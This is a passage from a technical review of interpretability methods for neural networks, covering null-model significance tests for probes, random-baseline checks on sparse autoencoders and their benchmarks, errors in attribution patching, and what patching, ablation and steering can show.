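The check became well known through work on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affected a classifier's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that such a map is useful for debugging a network only if it changes when the network's weights change. For the simple function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, a gradient-based explanation is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights always give a new explanation. They randomised the weights of trained networks, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time with the others fixed, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

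The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed. For most methods, the map for a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned from correct labels or random ones. Some numerical measures did separate maps that looked alike, so part of the failure came from judging maps by their appearance, because a map that traces the outline of a zero looks right whatever the network has learned.

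A year later, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with a related problem in language models. A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task by itself, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the activations. They therefore gave the probe a control task that the network could not have learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build one for parts of speech. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become an adverb, and then relabels the whole text accordingly. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

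selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy. A neural-network probe can therefore match a linear probe's accuracy while being much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model.

### A test against random networks

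*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns these checks into a general significance test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Make *B* randomised copies of the network, apply the whole method to each one, including training a new probe, and record those scores.
3. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

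If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Both counts include an extra 1 for the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its chance of finishing in the top four would be 4 ÷ 101. Without the extra 1, a researcher who tried only five random networks could report a p-value of zero if none of them matched or beat the trained one.

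The test is valid for any number of random networks *B*, but a small *B* limits how low the p-value can go. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100, which is low enough for a single probe but not for a search over many features. A researcher who tested each of 32,000 features separately would need about 640,000 random networks to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Treating the search as part of the method takes much less computation. The researcher searches all the features of each random network too, and records only the best score. Comparing the trained network's best score with these scores accounts for the multiple comparisons, because each comes from an equally large search.

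### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe. Each experiment used 100 randomised networks and ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers train the probe on nine-tenths of the data, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until each tenth has been the test set.

The first probe predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The researchers ran 1,000 sentences through BERT, averaged the activations over each sentence, and trained one linear probe per layer. At every layer, the probe did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the random networks. A BERT with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends largely on which words were in it, and a linear probe can learn that "awful" goes with negative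 reviews.

For parts of speech, the researchers used 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled text, and trained a probe at each layer of BERT to tag every token. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. The effects were also much smaller than when the baseline was always guessing the most common tag.

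The third experiment revisited a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, which probed language models for the locations of places. The researchers gave Pythia-160m the names of places and trained a probe to predict their latitude and longitude. This time, the null networks had random layers but kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45, and the random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored higher than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the null scores.

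*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model eventually learns to represent space beyond what its embeddings contain, but a gap of 25 standard deviations doesn't establish that by itself. Random layers lose some of the information in the embeddings, so trained layers that passed the embeddings along unchanged would also beat them easily. To support the conclusion, the trained layers need to exceed the embeddings' score of 0.45, not just the random layers' 0.38. The gap is also large in standard deviations partly because the random networks have similar scores.

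### What a failed test means

BERT's activations do contain information about sentiment, since the probe read it from them well above chance. The test measures how much better the probe does on the trained network than on random ones, and that difference can be small when the information is already easy to read from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. As a contrast, it suggests testing a property that no linear probe can read directly from the tokens.

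A failed test doesn't undermine the claim that the information is present, but it removes support for the claim that training produced the representation. The model may also use the information even if a random network would carry it too. A failure to beat the null may also only mean that the experiment was too small. In BERT's later layers, the advantage over the random networks was growing, and more sentences might have made it significant.

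Passing the test is also limited evidence, because a trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect. If training makes the length of an answer easier to read from the activations, a probe that tracks length instead of bias will score above the null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the test a low bar.

### Choosing a null model

Randomising every weight is only one option. What a researcher learns from a null model depends on what the null model preserves.

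| Null model | What stays the same | What it means if the null scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | The finding does not require any training |
| Random layers, learned embeddings | Also what the model learned about single tokens | Training the layers added nothing to the finding |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | The finding does not depend on the network's particular neurons |
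| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The score reflects chance or the probe's own capacity |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training did not produce the finding |

The researcher can also randomise one block of layers and leave the rest unchanged, to see whether the finding depends on what that block learned. To test a claim about individual neurons, the researcher can apply a random rotation to the activations, which makes each new entry a mixture of all the old ones. If as many new entries as old ones seem to represent French, the neurons had no special status. A rotation cannot test a claim that some property is decodable, because an ordinary linear probe does equally well on the rotated activations.

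Controls that use shuffled labels need the most care. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that a control task gives each word a single tag. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task.

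*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the labels. The method scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap, called selectivity, was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain information about random tags. But each tag is a function of the word, and the activations contain the word. A high score on the control task can therefore come from the network as well as from the probe.

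A shuffle can also destroy too much. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a given activation would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well just by recognising an activation's position. An ordinary shuffle would not have exposed such a probe, because it breaks the link between position and success along with every other link.

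The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same position. This kept the success rate at each position the same, so a probe that relied on position alone would have scored as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis did better on the real labels, so position alone can't explain their scores. On AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the average advantage was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

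The same approach would not have helped in Alam's audit of bias heads, because answers of the same length almost always had the same label, so shuffling labels among them would have changed very little.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random weights have been a more serious problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers often judge an SAE by how interpretable its features look. The standard measure is automated interpretability, in which one language model describes a feature and a second uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. The score measures how often these predictions are right.

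In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, with the weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to SAEs from the trained models. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned.

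Much of this result probably comes from structure already in the text. A random network still responds to the same word in similar ways each time, and an SAE feature that is active on one word or one stock phrase is easy to describe. The description can be accurate about the text without describing any learned computation.

The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title attributes the problem to the metrics. SAE researchers seem to have responded similarly. According to a comment summarising Twitter replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results as valid but attributed them partly to the particular interpretability pipeline. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the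 data rather than of the model.

### Partly random autoencoders

In February 2026, a second group turned the comparison around. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three baselines:

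- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.

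If good scores required learned features, these baselines should have done much worse than fully trained SAEs. Their headline scores were close to those of the trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In sparse probing, the researchers pick the one feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and test how well a classifier does using only that feature, where guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, they alter the features active on a word such as "Paris" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the average of success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving the others alone.

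The headline figures come from more than one baseline. The following scores are for one common type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
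| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came close to the trained one on sparse probing but fell far behind on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Choosing the best baseline for each measure favours the baselines. Still, it is troubling that a decoder of random directions comes within 0.03 of a trained one on even one test of whether features match concepts. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will align with the concept by chance.

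The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen feature reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given target is vanishingly small, but a feature can still move much closer to the target than it started. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to an orthogonal direction to about 0.3, sparse probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Most of the performance therefore remained when the decoder had little freedom to learn directions, which supports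 their argument, though the encoder was free to learn throughout.

Saying that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones also overstates some of the results. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, using three training seeds for each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three seeds are too few to treat the other comparisons as ties.

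Some near-ties on causal editing may reflect how the score works. At Gemma's layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, trained or not. On Llama, one frozen baseline had an explained variance of zero and sparse probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that has no effect leaves all the other facts unchanged, so it would get about half the maximum score. The layer 12 result is much more informative, because scores there ranged from 0.40 to 0.73.

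Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs can reconstruct artificial activations well without learning the right features. They made each activation by adding together a few of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

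They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design. This is feasible but takes time. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so a full randomisation test with 20 null SAEs would take about 240 hours, and its p-value could not go below 0.048.

### Can the benchmarks recognise a random autoencoder?

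The closest thing to a detailed reply from an SAE researcher is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026), an audit of six measures from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, which Chanin had helped to write. He damaged a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One version had random weights, with only the activation threshold tuned so that the usual number of features was active. The other kept its trained encoder but had its decoder directions shuffled, so each feature activated at the right times with the wrong direction.

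| Benchmark | Original SAE | Random SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

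The random SAE scored lower on every benchmark, although the gap on the last one is only about one and a half times the original's standard deviation between runs. This partly answers Korznikov and colleagues. Their baselines left at least half of the SAE free to learn, and an SAE that learns almost nothing does noticeably worse. But the random SAE still does fairly well. On sparse probing it scored 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the original and 0.5 for guessing, so comparing the original only with guessing would make the benefit of training look about three times as large as it is.

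The shuffled decoder shows a different problem with sparse probing and automated interpretability. Both depend only on when features are active, so giving every feature in an SAE the wrong direction doesn't lower its score. Steering a model with a feature requires the right direction, and a high interpretability score doesn't show that the direction is right.

The last two benchmarks detected both damaged SAEs but failed other checks. In spurious correlation removal, the researcher trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, the researcher ablates the features that matter most to a probe for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether probes for other categories are less affected. Chanin scored several SAEs repeatedly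 during training, which is similar to using partly trained checkpoints as null models. When he ablated 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, so the least trained SAEs scored highest. He also built a perfect SAE from the true features of artificial data. At the standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using both benchmarks.

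Sparse probing was more reliable, since its scores on the artificial data generally rose with the similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones. But it distinguished poorly between good SAEs. With 16 features, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing on artificial data, because both need real language.

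Repeating a benchmark on the same SAE with new random seeds also changes the score. From five repeats on one standard SAE, Chanin estimates that two single-run scores on one-feature sparse probing must be at least 0.035 apart for the difference to be reliable. Scores of 0.72 and 0.69 are closer than that. When he trained four similar SAE variants from three seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. He tested only one language model, so the figures may differ for others.

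## How often do fast screening scores disagree with direct interventions?

A feature can beat a random network on a benchmark and still have no effect on the model's output. Activation patching can test for an effect, but each patch takes a separate run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the large language model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs.

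To save compute, researchers rank a model's components with a faster score and patch only those at the top. Some scores estimate the effect of patching. Others measure only how closely a feature's activation correlates with the behaviour, and they are much worse at predicting the results of interventions. Patching also has limits as evidence, but it is the usual standard for judging these scores.

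### Estimating every patch at once

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher runs the model on the original ("clean") prompt and on a corrupted version, and records the activations. The backward pass, a calculation also used in training, then gives the gradient for every activation in the clean run, meaning how fast the output measure would change if that activation moved slightly. For each component:

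estimated effect = (*a′* − *a*) · ∂*L*/∂*a*

Here *a* and *a′* are the component's clean and corrupted activations, and *L* is the output measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The estimate is exact if the gradient is constant from *a* to *a′*.

A gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the clean and corrupted runs. In an invented example, an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the output measure is the first token's share, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*s*), where *s* is the difference between the two tokens' scores. In the clean run, *s* is 6 and the share is 0.998. The function is saturated (almost flat) there, with a gradient of only 0.0025. In the corrupted run, *s* is −2 and the share is 0.119. The estimated effect of patching the corrupted value of *s* into the clean run is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, but patching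 would lower the share by 0.88, over 40 times as much.

The estimate can also be too large. If *s* starts at 0, where the gradient is 0.25, and moves to 6, the estimated change in the share is +1.5, which is impossible because the share cannot exceed 1. The true change is +0.5.

### Measured errors

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to the connections between components and kept those with the largest estimates as the circuit. On three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand, this approach recovered the known circuits better on average than ACDC, a slower method that patches connections and prunes the unimportant ones.

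The individual estimates were much less accurate. On one task, the estimates and the patched effects had an R² of 0.27. Syed and colleagues infer from the slope of the best-fit line, 0.531, that attribution patching makes connections look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone doesn't establish this, because a correlation this weak (about 0.52) would produce a slope of about a half even if the two sets of scores had the same spread. They have better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying connections. When they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the effect levelled off, so a straight line from the clean value overshot. Evidently the estimates can sort connections roughly even when their sizes are unreliable.

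Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they took the five components with the largest effects under activation patching and expressed the average error of the estimates for these components as a percentage of the range of true effects. This error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent, with a median of 29. It was above 40 per cent in all five models tested on recalling facts.

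### Components that nobody tests

Researchers who patch the components that a screen ranks highly will discover any that are unimportant. But they won't patch an important component that the screen ranks too low, so the circuit will omit it without any sign that something is missing. For example, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching underestimated the effect of one GPT-2 attention head by a factor of 4.4 on the two-names task that Mahale also used. The head had the seventh-largest true effect but was ranked 27th, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

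Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on false negatives. They studied Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, mostly on single pairs of prompts, and found two common causes.

One cause of disagreement is saturated attention, as in the invented example. It mainly affects queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares to compute its attention weights. Kramár and colleagues recompute these weights exactly for each changed query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. It would give the exact answer in the invented example, because the output measure there is the attention weight itself.

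The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then average the absolute values of the results. This recovered three badly underestimated neurons. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled there.

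AtP\*, the method that combines both changes, may still miss some components. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of components. For each low-ranked component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. These averages should differ if the component has a large effect. They use the differences to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. They assume that the effects of components roughly add up when the components are patched together.

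Zhang and Wang object that repairs near the patched component do not correct the main source of error, which is how the rest of the network responds. They found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a component's own function and the curvature of the output measure. Both groups may be right, because Zhang and Wang tested whole attention heads and MLP components, while the attention repair applies to queries and keys.

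### Averaging the gradient and correcting for curvature

Integrated gradients are a more general fix. The researcher averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs instead of using the gradient at one point. In the attention example, averaging at *s* = 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives a gradient of 0.111 and an estimated effect of −0.89, compared with a true effect of −0.88.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced this idea to circuit discovery as EAP-IG, which computes the gradients on blends of the two inputs. The blends also make it possible to use KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

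EAP-IG has several variants. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, distinguishes blending the inputs once from blending the activations separately at each layer. The second takes more computation. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path between the clean and corrupted runs with one that adjusts to the gradients, to reduce the effect of saturation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG also need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which natural text doesn't always provide.

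Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order correction, ½ δᵀ*H*δ, where δ is the change in activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Each correction takes an extra backward pass for one component, so they first decide which components need it. They divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and flag the component if the ratio is above a threshold, which they suggest setting at 0.3. In the attention example, the corrected estimate is still only −0.10, but the ratio is about 4, so the component is flagged.

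On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40 per cent of components. It caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. These figures imply that about 16 per cent of all estimates were wrong by more than half.

The table shows the percentage by which the repairs reduced the errors on the five most important components. "Names" is the task of working out who receives something.

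| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps | Gradient averaged over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

A single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but more than doubled it on Pythia's names task. The corrections worked well on GPT-2 but did little for factual recall. Averaging the gradient over enough points along a patch's path gives the patch's exact effect. Two different refinements levelled off at almost the same error, so most of the remaining error on factual recall probably comes from something other than curvature.

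A researcher can also measure some of the errors directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which Zhang and Wang wrote with Minxing Zheng, uses exact patches on a small sample of components to correct the estimates for the rest. When a task has many prompts, exact patches on a few of them show which components have recurring errors, and this helps the researcher choose what to patch on later prompts.

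### Scores based on correlation

In many SAE studies, researchers choose features whose activations vary with some behaviour, then steer or ablate them. The score used to choose the features doesn't estimate the effect of an intervention. Guo and colleagues tested how well such scores predict the results of these interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks that included naming capital cities and simple addition. The scores were correlations, rank tests, differences in average activation, linear probe coefficients, and FDFI, a measure of importance that allows for dependence between features.

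In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results.

For a broader comparison, they used each feature's probe coefficient to predict how much an intervention would change the output. When they steered by a small amount, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the actual response, depending on the model. The gradient estimate was almost exact, as expected, because a gradient is defined by the response to a very small step.

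Ablation was a harder test. The gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases with a nonzero effect, and the probe in only 17 to 35 per cent. Random guessing would get about half right, but Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicted no change for features that were never active at the last token, the only one it read. In about a third of the ablations on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted a negligible change and the gradient a larger one. On Llama the share was only 4 per cent, so these cases explain little of the probe's poor result there, although that result rests on only 23 feature-task pairs.

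Correlation can fail to predict the effect of an intervention even with unlimited data. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Ordinary prompts show how the model responds to activations that occur naturally, but steering may push an activation in a direction in which it never naturally varies. In this study, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so nearly all of a typical steering direction lay outside the variation within the group.

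The choice of score also affected which features looked best for steering. The gradient estimate ranked the most effective candidate first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for FDFI and 1 for the probe coefficient. Guo and colleagues specified this comparison after seeing their main results. They set the steering strength to the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the actual response differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for most features, so even this score needs checking at the strength the researcher plans to use.

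### Features that recognise a concept but don't produce it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers a reason why activation is a poor guide to steering. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, and others mainly promote words in the output. To tell them apart, the researchers project each feature's direction onto the vocabulary and list the top 20 tokens. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on those tokens. To get its output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list.

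In a sample of 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, and high output scores were mostly in the last third. One feature activated on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature associated with hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent text about a girl's hair.

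Dropping features with low output scores roughly doubled the rate at which steering produced the expected words. That result is partly circular, because the filter and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. AxBench, which also scores whether the text is fluent and follows instructions, is a better test. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published results for SAEs, but in their own rerun, SAEs beat those published results even without filtering. Compared with the rerun, their strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2).

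Their intervention also changes more than one feature, because it replaces the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. The measured effect therefore includes the reconstruction error, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns. Guo and colleagues avoided this by adding the error back.

Using only the SAE's weights to predict which features are easy to steer would take even less computation, because it doesn't require running the model. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Look Before You Steer* by measuring how closely other features' directions cluster around a given feature's direction. The AUROC ranged from 0.610 to 0.822, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to replace a trial intervention.

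### When the screen creates the finding

Fine-tuning turns a base model, which continues text, into a chat model. To find out what fine-tuning adds, Lindsey and other researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features, similar to an SAE's, trained on the activations of both models together. Each feature has one activation value but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If the base model's direction has zero length, the feature seems to represent a concept that only the chat model has.

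Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training objective was producing many of these "chat-only" features. To keep the number of active features low, the objective includes a penalty for each one:

penalty = *f* × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

where *f* is the feature's activation. This penalty can remove a weak direction completely. In a simplified example, a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, *f* is 1, and training minimises the squared error plus 0.5 times the penalty. The best length for the chat direction is 0.75. For the base direction it is zero, because any greater length adds more to the penalty than it saves in error. The concept then looks new even though the base model has it.

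The penalty also does not discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept in two. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2*f*. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together can have the same total penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

Researchers checked the chat-only features by calculating how strongly each one's chat direction appeared in the base model's activations, as a fraction of its strength in the chat model. The fraction is near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. They measured this separately in the part of the activations that the crosscoder had rebuilt, where split concepts should appear, and in the part it had missed, where removed directions should appear. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in a crosscoder for the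 base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B failed the check. Crosscoders trained independently by other researchers had similar problems, so repeating the training would not have exposed the error.

To fix this, Minder and colleagues changed the crosscoder's training objective to BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising the lengths of their directions. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of the allowed active features instead of one. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check.

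They then tested the features by adding sets of them to the base model's activations, passing the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions near the start of each response. For the new crosscoder, adding the half of the features with the largest difference in length between their two directions reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, and adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. For the original crosscoder, the half with the largest difference did no better than the other half. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78 per cent for both crosscoders. The original crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the new one, but its labels for which features were new to the chat model were unreliable.

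The repaired method still can't tell whether the chat model learned a new concept or activates an existing one in new situations. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to rebuild also accounted for slightly more of the difference in behaviour than their features did.

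## What does an intervention on the model prove?

A probe can read a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a sentence, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring the change in behaviour. For example, it erased the information about each word's part of speech and passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts words. The paper found that a probe's high accuracy does not mean the model uses the property for its predictions.

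Patching, ablation and steering all change the model's computation, but they support different claims, and each can succeed for a reason other than the one the researcher had in mind.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
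2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the model answers "Paris" in step 3 but not in step 2, the component probably matters for the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" (LD) is the logarithm of the odds between them. Then:

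patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) ÷ (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the model's preference for "Paris".

Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give opposite results. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the answer alone. Restoring one head in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting one loses it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss important components.

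| Intervention | Usual measure | What a clear effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into corrupted run | Share of the logit difference restored | This activation is sufficient to restore the answer |
| Corrupted activation into clean run | Share of the logit difference lost | This activation is necessary for the answer |
| Ablation | Fall in accuracy or logit difference | Something at this place is necessary |
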